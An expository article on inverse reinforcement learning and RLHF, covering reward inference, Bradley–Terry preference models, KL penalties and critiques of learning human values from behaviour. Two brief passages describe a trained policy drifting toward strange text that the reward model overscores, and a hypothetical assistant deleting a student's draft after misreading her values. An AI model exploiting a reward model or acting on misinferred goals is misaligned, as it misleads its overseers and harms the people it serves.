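# Which simplifying assumptions of robotics inverse reinforcement learning returned in RLHF

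## How machines learn a reward from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. It developed around 2000 in robotics and machine learning, where researchers found it easier to show a machine how to drive or fly than to define good driving or flying. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a later method with a related aim. People compare a machine's outputs, a model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the machine is then trained to produce outputs that the model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and others have used it for their own language models.

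Some researchers proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values and act on them (value learning). Critics objected that it relied on assumptions that suited little beyond narrow robot tasks. RLHF later came into wide use through largely separate engineering work. Which of IRL's assumptions returned with it, and do the critics' objections still apply?

### The vocabulary, on a highway

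*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its running example, which can also illustrate the basic terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the car's lane and speed and the positions of the other cars. An *action* is what the driver does next, such as braking or changing lanes. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes by assigning probabilities to several actions. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as driving from on-ramp to exit, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

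A *reward function* gives each state a number. Abbeel and Ng build theirs from features, which are measurements between 0 and 1 of things a driver might care about, each with a weight. Put a weight of −0.9 on having just collided and +0.1 on being in the middle lane, and each moment in the middle lane earns 0.1 while a crash costs 0.9. Rewards that lie further ahead count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away shrinks by γ multiplied by itself t times. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 35% of its worth; at γ = 0.99 it keeps about 90%. The value of a policy is then

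value = the expected sum of γ^t × R(s_t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

where s_t is the state at step t and R is the reward function.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with the highest value, but the reward function is hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could state the reward weights for "driving well". They reported that engineers in practice repeatedly adjusted such weights by hand until the behaviour looked right.

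### Inverse reinforcement learning: behaviour in, reward out

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner receives a description of the environment without the reward, plus some expert trajectories. It returns a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

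Copying the expert's actions without learning a reward fails quickly on a highway, because the traffic differs on every trip. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives a more general reason to learn a reward: a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still describes the task and a learner can use it to find a new policy.

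Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, starts with an arbitrary policy. It searches for the feature weights under which the expert outscores that policy by the widest margin, and these weights serve as a guess at what the expert cares about. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds it to a collection with the first. The algorithm next searches for weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection, and it repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a negligible lead. At that point, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's real weights, whatever they are.

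The procedure can end without having found the real weights, and there is a reason to expect that. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. The most embarrassing is the one that is zero everywhere. If nothing earns anything, all policies tie for best, the expert's included, so "this driver is indifferent to everything, crashes included" is always a valid answer. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out the condition that Ng and Russell proved for a finite set of states. Call the expert's action in every state a₁. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for each alternative action a,

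(P_a₁ − P_a) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here R is the list of rewards, one per state, P_a is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy. So the condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds.

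Excluding the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the same demonstrations. Some differ only in scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards that differ in substance are a more serious problem. Suppose a driver starts in the middle lane and stays there for the whole trip. She may like the middle lane or dislike changing lanes, and the recording fits both explanations. The two rewards predict different behavior only when roadworks force her into the right lane. If she likes the middle lane, she moves back afterwards, but if she dislikes changing lanes, she stays where she is. Until then, a learner that inferred the wrong reward would make no visible mistakes.

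Even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit to Russell in 1998. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added their own preferences. They favoured rewards that put the largest gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and those with small rewards, in only a few states. These preferences are reasonable, but nothing in the expert's behaviour confirms them.

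### RLHF, step by step

Demonstrations also have a practical limit, because somebody has to be able to give a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that IRL struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging a behaviour is easier than performing it, so a person who cannot do a backflip can still tell which of two simulated robots did the better one.

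*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the modern method to work in 2017 in which people chose between stretches of an agent's play in Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3.

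The terms used for driving apply readily to text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The language model is the policy, and the environment only appends the token. This provides everything a reinforcement learner needs except the reward. Lambert explains that in practice RLHF usually treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action, after which the episode ends. With a single step there is nothing to discount, so γ is 1.

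**Sampling outputs.** The process needs a model that already answers questions tolerably. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model then produced several responses to each prompt in a larger set.

**Collecting comparisons.** Raters rank the responses to a prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,000 prompts.

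**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Raters never supply that number, only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B),

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

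Only the gap between the scores matters. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests a polite apology and a new date; response B advises the student to say he was busy. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A with a probability of 73%. A gap of 0 would mean 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. (The formula also commits its users to a view of how people err: at random, and less often as the gap widens.)

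Training adjusts the network so that the choices the raters really made become as probable as possible. With y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one, the loss for a single comparison is

loss = −log P(y_w preferred to y_l)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the rater in the example picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is about 1.31, and the correction is larger: the push to change the score gap is proportional to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite choice, 0.73 rather than 0.27.

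Comparisons remove the worst ambiguity in IRL. A reward model that gives every response zero predicts a coin flip each time and incurs a loss of 0.69 per pair, so if the data contain any consistent preference, another reward model will fit them better. Some ambiguity remains, and Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function fits the choices best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) formally analyzes this ambiguity for preferences between trajectories and for IRL. In the simplest case, adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the formula's predicted choices between those responses unchanged.

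**Training the policy under a KL penalty.** The reward model now stands in for the raters. The language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would push the language model toward whatever scores highest, including strange text unlike anything the raters compared, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

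objective = average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. The developer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to that model.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model gives each of the student's two responses a 50% chance, the trained policy produces the polite answer 73% of the time with β = 1, 52% with β = 10, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. If the polite answer had instead started at one chance in a thousand, training with β = 1 would raise it to less than three in a thousand. The final behaviour therefore depends on both what raters preferred and what the starting model was already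 likely to write.

Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were of outputs from the imitation-trained models, and some were of outputs from later policies.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model. Since the best policy is a known function of the reward, developers can express the difference in reward between two responses in terms of how much the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each. They can then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This makes training much simpler but keeps the same assumption about human choice.

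Zeng and colleagues also show how close IRL and RLHF are, since both can be treated as finding the reward that makes observed human choices most probable. They differ in the options the person chooses from. A comparison is a choice between the two options shown, while a demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done, so the learning algorithm has to rely on the assumption that all those options are known.

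RLHF is now "just one piece of post-training", Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition. The other pieces include imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. For open-ended tasks with no answer to check, *RubricHub* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics as the source of feedback. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics split quality into explicit criteria that a language model can judge one by one, and the training system then combines the results into a single reward. RLHF is still the main method for training on human preferences, which Lambert associates largely with style and with qualities that are hard to quantify.

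### Five simplifications

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, warned that "vestigial assumptions" from earlier technologies can resurface in RLHF as blind spots. Their history covers economics, philosophy and control theory. Five simplifications from robotics IRL have recognisable counterparts in RLHF.

| Simplification | In robotics IRL | In RLHF |
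|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | The expert performs one bounded task, and the learner cuts trajectories off after a finite number of steps | One prompt and one response usually make up the whole episode |
| One noise formula for human choice | The expert acts optimally, or departs from the optimum only by random error | The Bradley–Terry model turns every score gap into a choice probability |
| Many people treated as one | One expert stands for the right way to do the task | Comparisons from many raters train a single reward model |
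| Fixed preferences | A "true" reward function stays the same throughout | The reward model keeps its scores fixed while the policy trains |
| Judging the reward by the policy | The learner succeeds if it performs about as well as the expert, whatever reward it inferred | Developers mainly ask whether raters prefer the trained model's outputs |

The two entries in a table row are seldom identical. A helicopter project that learned from one pilot had no disagreement between demonstrators to average out, whereas RLHF combines the judgments of dozens of people into one score. The noise assumption applied to a driver's every steering movement in IRL, but applies to a rater's choice between two texts in RLHF. Similar assumptions are also weak evidence that RLHF inherited them from IRL, since an engineer who has never read an IRL paper might choose a single reward model because it takes less compute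 to train than forty.

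## What robotics researchers assumed, and why it was safe for their tasks

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on driving makes four of the five simplifications, most of them explicitly. Researchers added the fifth, a formula for human error, to IRL in 2007 and 2008. In the robotics work, the damage each simplification could do was limited, or a person was in a position to notice it.

### From demonstrations to a policy

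The designer chooses k features for the algorithm to use. In the driving task, these describe the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver's real reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w* · φ(s). Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w* is the unknown list of weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

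A weighted sum makes it possible to compress a long drive into k numbers. For each feature, add up its value at every step, discount later steps by γ^t as before, and average over the runs that a policy might produce. The resulting list, μ(π), holds the policy's *feature expectations*. A car that never leaves the middle lane scores 1 + γ + γ² + … on the middle-lane feature, which comes to 100 at γ = 0.99. The value of a policy π is then

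value(π) = E[Σ γ^t w* · φ(s_t)] = w* · μ(π)

Nobody knows w*, but anyone with recordings or a simulator can estimate μ, and the algorithm works entirely with these estimates. It first averages the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations to get the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. Each round of the loop described earlier then looks for weights w, as a vector of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead t over every policy found so far. For each earlier policy j, this means

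w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + t

The loop stops once t is no larger than ε, a tolerance that the designer sets in advance.

Geometrically, every policy is a point in k-dimensional space, and the search for weights finds the direction in which the expert's point is furthest from the others. The algorithm then picks the next policy to lie as far as possible in that direction, which closes the gap. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, after a number of rounds that grows only a little faster than the number of features. The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still describes most IRL algorithms as a loop of two coupled steps.

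When the loop stops, the designer has to turn a collection of policies into a single driver. The designer can test the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, which requires examining at most k + 1 of them. Alternatively, a short calculation can, without human judgment, assign probabilities to the policies so that if the car draws one at random at the start of each trip, its average feature expectations are within ε of the expert's.

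### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose that a policy π̃ has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Its performance under the expert's real reward then differs from the expert's by

|value(π̃) − value(π_E)| = |w* · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 also have length at most 1. The argument doesn't use the value of w*, so it covers every reward function of this form.

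That explains why Abbeel and Ng could concede that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the real reward. The driver who stays in the middle lane, for example, may like that lane or may dislike changing lanes. If the features include both lane position and lane changes, an apprentice that matches her on both will satisfy her whichever explanation is right. But the guarantee applies only to the environment in which the apprentice matched her, so it no longer holds when roadworks change the road.

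Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and 30% of the agent's moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Since the researchers had generated the reward themselves, they could score the learner against it. The learner performed nearly as well as the expert after only a few demonstrations, while simpler methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. However, their formula for how many demonstrations are sufficient in theory gives about a billion for 64 features, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

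The driving test had no known reward. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane, "nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible, and another style meant staying in the middle lane and ignoring all traffic. After running the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style, the researchers chose a policy by inspection and judged that it had captured the style every time.

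The learned policies mostly matched their demonstrators. The nice demonstrator had no collisions and the policy learned from it had almost none, and both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The nasty policy was in collision 13% of the time, against 12% for its demonstrator, but it used the middle lane much less (32% against 47%). The weights behind the chosen policies also made sense, although the theory did not guarantee this. The weight on collisions was negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one.

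### A minute of driving and a single driver

In theory a trajectory goes on forever, while a recording has to stop. Abbeel and Ng cut trajectories off after H steps and worked out the cost. No feature value exceeds 1, so everything after the cut can add at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ)

to a feature's total. Setting this equal to ε gives H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)), which they called the ε-horizon. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 it is about 687 steps, and the price of ignoring the rest is an error of at most 0.1 on a scale that runs to 100. The simulator ran at ten steps per second. If the same discount factor applied there, 687 steps would be a little over a minute, and the demonstrations lasted two.

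The bound depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.999 the same tolerance requires about 9,200 steps. At γ = 0.99, a crash 1,000 steps from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a crash now, so a designer who picks that value assumes that distant consequences hardly matter. This assumption seems reasonable for highway driving, since a bad lane change usually causes trouble within seconds.

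The assumption of one expert with one fixed reward held because of how the researchers set up the experiment. They recorded each driving style separately and ran the algorithm on one recording at a time, so the learner never had to reconcile the nice driver with the nasty one. Each recording lasted two minutes, which left little time for a driver's preferences to change.

Later helicopter work relied on the same assumption, with better evidence for it. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre from an expert pilot and typically kept the best five. They treated these as noisy versions of a single trajectory that the pilot had intended to fly. Their algorithm estimated that trajectory and the timing of each demonstration together, rather than simply averaging the demonstrations, because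 they ran at different speeds and the average of several flyable paths may be one that a helicopter can't fly. The resulting controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better, as one would expect if the differences between the demonstrations really were mistakes. The assumption was reasonable for this task because a pilot who attempts the same flip ten times has one goal.

### Noisy experts

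Feature matching runs into trouble when demonstrators make mistakes. Perhaps no sensible reward makes their behaviour optimal, and many different mixtures of policies can reproduce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among them. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature totals, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When the outcome of each action is certain, this distribution has a simple form. For a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ and reward weights θ,

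P(ζ) = e^(θ · f_ζ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all paths. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the case with two options, people err at random and seldom by much. Researchers call this assumption *Boltzmann rationality*. To fit θ, the algorithm compares the demonstrated feature totals with the totals that its current model predicts and adjusts the weights by the difference. Once the two agree, the feature expectations match, and the 2004 guarantee carries over.

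Ramachandran and Amir, and separately Neu and Szepesvári, had already used noisy models in 2007, in which a person errs at each individual action. Ziebart and colleagues instead applied the noise to whole paths, and illustrated the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One splits off at the first junction, while the other two share a road and divide later. A model with noise at each action gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, merely because of where the junctions lie, whereas the path model gives each route a third.

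"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that applied noise to each action, instead of to whole routes, reached 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The choice between the two noise models therefore made a small difference.

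These figures don't show that taxi drivers' errors are random. Suppose drivers avoid left turns because they wrongly believe the turns waste time. The model would assign a high cost to left turns and predict the routes correctly, but it would be wrong about what the drivers want. That mistake is harmless when the goal is to predict routes. The researchers also made the routes easier to model by discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, and by comparing each route only with other reasonably good ones.

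The project also merged all 25 drivers into what Ziebart and colleagues called a "collective utility function", an example from the IRL literature of treating many people as one. Merging the drivers suited a forecast of what taxi drivers in general would do, and the researchers noted that a route recommender could easily adapt to a single user by watching that person drive.

### Drivers with different goals

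By 2011 the field had methods for demonstrators who want different things. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, pointed out that much earlier work on several experts had assumed that they shared one reward function and differed only in reliability. Their own method receives a pile of unlabelled trajectories and sorts them by the goal that best explains each one. It starts with K random guesses at a reward function and alternates between two steps:

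- For every trajectory i and every guess j, it computes the probability z_ij that someone pursuing reward j produced trajectory i. This is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in the trajectory under reward j, times the current share of group j, rescaled so that the K probabilities sum to 1.
- It then runs IRL once for each group on all the trajectories, giving trajectory i the weight z_ij, and it updates each group's share to the average of its z_ij.

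A trajectory can belong partly to several groups. In one test, two simulated experts crossed a small grid with puddles, which one expert avoided and the other ignored. From 12 trajectories, the method separated the two experts correctly and divided the ambiguous trajectories between groups. The researchers had asked for five groups, and the method returned two distinct policies plus three copies.

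The second test used the simulated highway again, with one person imitating four drivers. The "safe" driver avoided both collisions and the grass, and the "student" avoided collisions but did not mind driving on the grass. The other two hit every car they could. After sorting the recordings into groups, the learner was given a new stretch of the student's driving. It estimated how likely each group was to have produced that stretch and averaged the groups' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The policy trained on this average did better by the student's standard than a policy trained on the new stretch alone or one trained on everybody's recordings as if they came from a single expert. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues concluded that mixing data from several experts is undesirable.

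Others addressed the problem at about the same time. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), allowed each demonstration to come from a different expert or task. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), wrote that the assumption of a single reward function is hard to meet in practice. They used a statistical model that infers from the data how many groups the demonstrations fall into.

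According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most of these methods handle only discrete states and do not extend to large continuous state spaces. Choosing the number of groups is also still a problem. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested a leading method on a simulated hopping robot with three styles of movement. When told to expect three groups, the method sorted the trajectories perfectly, scoring 1, but its score fell to 0.58 with six groups and 0.42 with twelve. Their own method, which does not need the number, found twelve groups in data from a simulated arm trained to do six things. The arm did each of them with its elbow either up or down, so whether to count six intentions or twelve depends on what the user needs to know.

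### When the bets hold

The 2004 guarantee assumes that the features include whatever the expert cares about. Small omissions do limited harm. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* shows that, for a closely related algorithm at γ = 0.99, an omission worth up to 1% of the maximum reward at each step adds at most 2% of the maximum total to the error. This limit does not protect against large omissions. Abbeel and Ng mentioned keeping clear of pedestrians as something that drivers care about, but their features covered only lanes and other cars. An apprentice that matched those features could have behaved in any way around pedestrians. This was safe for their task because the simulated highway had no pedestrians.

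A designer can list everything relevant only if the task is narrow, as most IRL tasks were. Arora and Doshi wrote in 2018 that existing methods did not scale well beyond a few dozen states or about ten actions. They also warned that the results are sensitive to the chosen features and to the learner's model of how actions change the world. The Pittsburgh road map had far more states, but its roads behaved predictably and its features were easy to name.

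The expert must also be good. Syed and Schapire pointed out that the 2004 guarantee keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, whether the expert is good or bad. In their driving simulator, a deliberately terrible driver caused 2.23 collisions per second, and so did the apprentice that copied it. Given demonstrations from the same driver, their own algorithm avoided every collision because the designer had specified in advance that collisions are bad and speed is good.

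Where these conditions failed, the last safeguard was a person who looked at the result. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, recorded a pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm with 24 features. The weights it produced were often unsafe to fly. The researchers kept the basic loop but set the weights by hand, raising or lowering them for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter project with the same number of features as an early success in which IRL learned the pilot's preferences, but by the original account people did much of that learning. The team also found a controller that worked in simulation before each test flight. Such a check works only if designers can run a policy safely and recognize for themselves when it fails.

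## The objections to inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values

Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL with Ng, later became the best-known advocate of using it to teach AI systems human values. This is a harder problem than the driving task, where Abbeel and Ng only needed to imitate the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish these two purposes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A system can imitate a demonstrator even if it is wrong about the demonstrator's intentions, but a system that has to find out what people want must get their intentions right.

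### Telling mistakes from values

In 2015 Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the 2017 Atari work on learning from comparisons, asked whether value learning is feasible even under ideal conditions. Suppose that computing power is unlimited and that a lookup table lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He named this "the easy goal inference problem", since it removes every practical obstacle, and judged it wide open. His argument has four premises:

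1. In the long run, many important uses of AI require better decisions than the available human experts make.
2. A perfect prediction of what people do only enables a system to do the same.
3. To do better, the system must know which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes, so that it can drop those and keep the rest.
4. Predictive accuracy cannot identify the mistakes, because an accurate model has to reproduce them along with everything else.

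The model of human error is therefore "the main affair", though IRL researchers had treated it as a technical detail. Their error models were very simple and mostly added random noise to otherwise good choices.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes errors are random treats the student as equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the work, so it cannot correct for students' actual optimism. Assuming the wrong bias may be worse. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

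More data would not help, since the argument holds even if all of a person's behaviour is known. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health effects or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments would not be serving his values. One reply, which Christiano had also explored, is to predict what people would choose after long reflection or expert advice, on the premise that such choices are closer to their values. Steinhardt and Evans thought it would be challenging to turn this into a workable and safe algorithm.

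The argument depends on its first premise, so it doesn't apply to a system that only has to match people. Christiano also accepted that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thought the approach could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The 2010 helicopter work fits this view, since the pilot's errors seem to have been close to random, while a city planner's are unlikely to be.

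### Any behaviour fits any reward

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this rule cannot separate an agent's mistakes from its values either.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward R and a *planner* p. The reward is what the person wants. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the environment and the complete policy π.

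Every reward then fits. For any R, choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. More troubling is the pair that reverses both parts. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that −p pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A driver who never crashes may dislike crashes and drive well, or she may want crashes and always choose the action least likely to cause one. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on every road, so watching her drive in new conditions cannot show which is correct. In the earlier example of the driver in the middle lane, watching the driver at roadworks could settle the question.

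Most people would dismiss the second driver as absurd, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no pair that explains π can be much simpler than π itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum, including two that need only π and a few lines of code. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero. The other combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, which implies that the person has never made a mistake.

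The true pair is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture with qualitative support, and they concede that program length depends on the programming language and that someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Their argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture. In any ordinary language, the reversed pair is only slightly longer than the true pair, so even if the true pair were the simplest explanation, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

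Because behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants, the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and illustrate the need for them with a poker player who holds a strong hand against a confident opponent and decides to call. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, although the rewards are exact opposites. Somebody who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which reward she has, but only if they had some confidence about what each step represented.

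People judge what others want and when they make mistakes all the time, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They see "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough to learn human values.

Shah and colleagues tested that hope. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks. Either of these last two assumptions rules out the reversed pair. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planners of simulated agents on small navigation maps. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Learning the planner yielded better rewards than assuming the wrong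 bias, but the network approximated exact planning poorly, and the losses from this outweighed the gains. Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with knowledge of human biases.

A bias that the learner knows about can even be useful. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so the learner finds out nothing about those rewards from its choice. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which reward is larger.

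All working IRL systems make some normative assumption, usually that people are nearly optimal. Part of every reward they infer therefore comes from this assumption, which behavioural data alone cannot verify.

### Alice's nine days and other misread lives

Steinhardt and Evans studied what happens when such an assumption is wrong in its details. They start from the premise that nobody observes values directly, so a learner improves only by predicting actions. If a wrong picture of someone's circumstances predicts those actions about as well as the right one, the learner can settle on the wrong values without any visible failure. They named three things the learner might get wrong.

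One objection is that the learner must know what the person could have done. If it assumes people had an option they lacked, it will infer that they value avoiding that option. With data such as video, the learner must also decide what counts as an action. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but labeling it as an action assumes that it does.

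Another objection is that a learner may wrongly assume the person had full knowledge. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a learner that assumes they already knew would infer something like a desire for a walk. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is still a problem in medicine. Records often omit things the clinician saw, so sound decisions look poor and the learned rewards may mislead. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the clinician's actions appear optimal. People also overlook things in plain view. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares standard IRL, which assumes unlimited attention, with a model of drivers whose attention is limited. The IRL model could fit the drivers'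 behaviour by giving them a bonus for crossing patches of ice.

Some people are still finding out what they like. A viewer may try several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues assume only that a person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero as she learns. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her latest choice. But no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of her rewards, because for each algorithm there is a possible learner for whom its total error grows in proportion to time. A guarantee is possible under the stronger assumption that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule and her own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth.

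The third possible error concerns long-term plans and how people carry them out. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings a reward R that the learner has to infer, and each day of delay lowers her utility by a tiny amount. A rational agent would do the task on day 1 if R is greater than 1, since waiting gains nothing, and would never do it if R is smaller, but Alice does it on day 9.

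Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on Alice's choices day by day. One version assumed that she was rational apart from random noise of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, which would mean that she did not care about the task. When she did the task, the estimate of R rose back to about where it had started. A rational agent would have done the task at once or never, so this version could explain the full sequence only by assuming that her choices were very noisy, and noisy choices reveal little about R.

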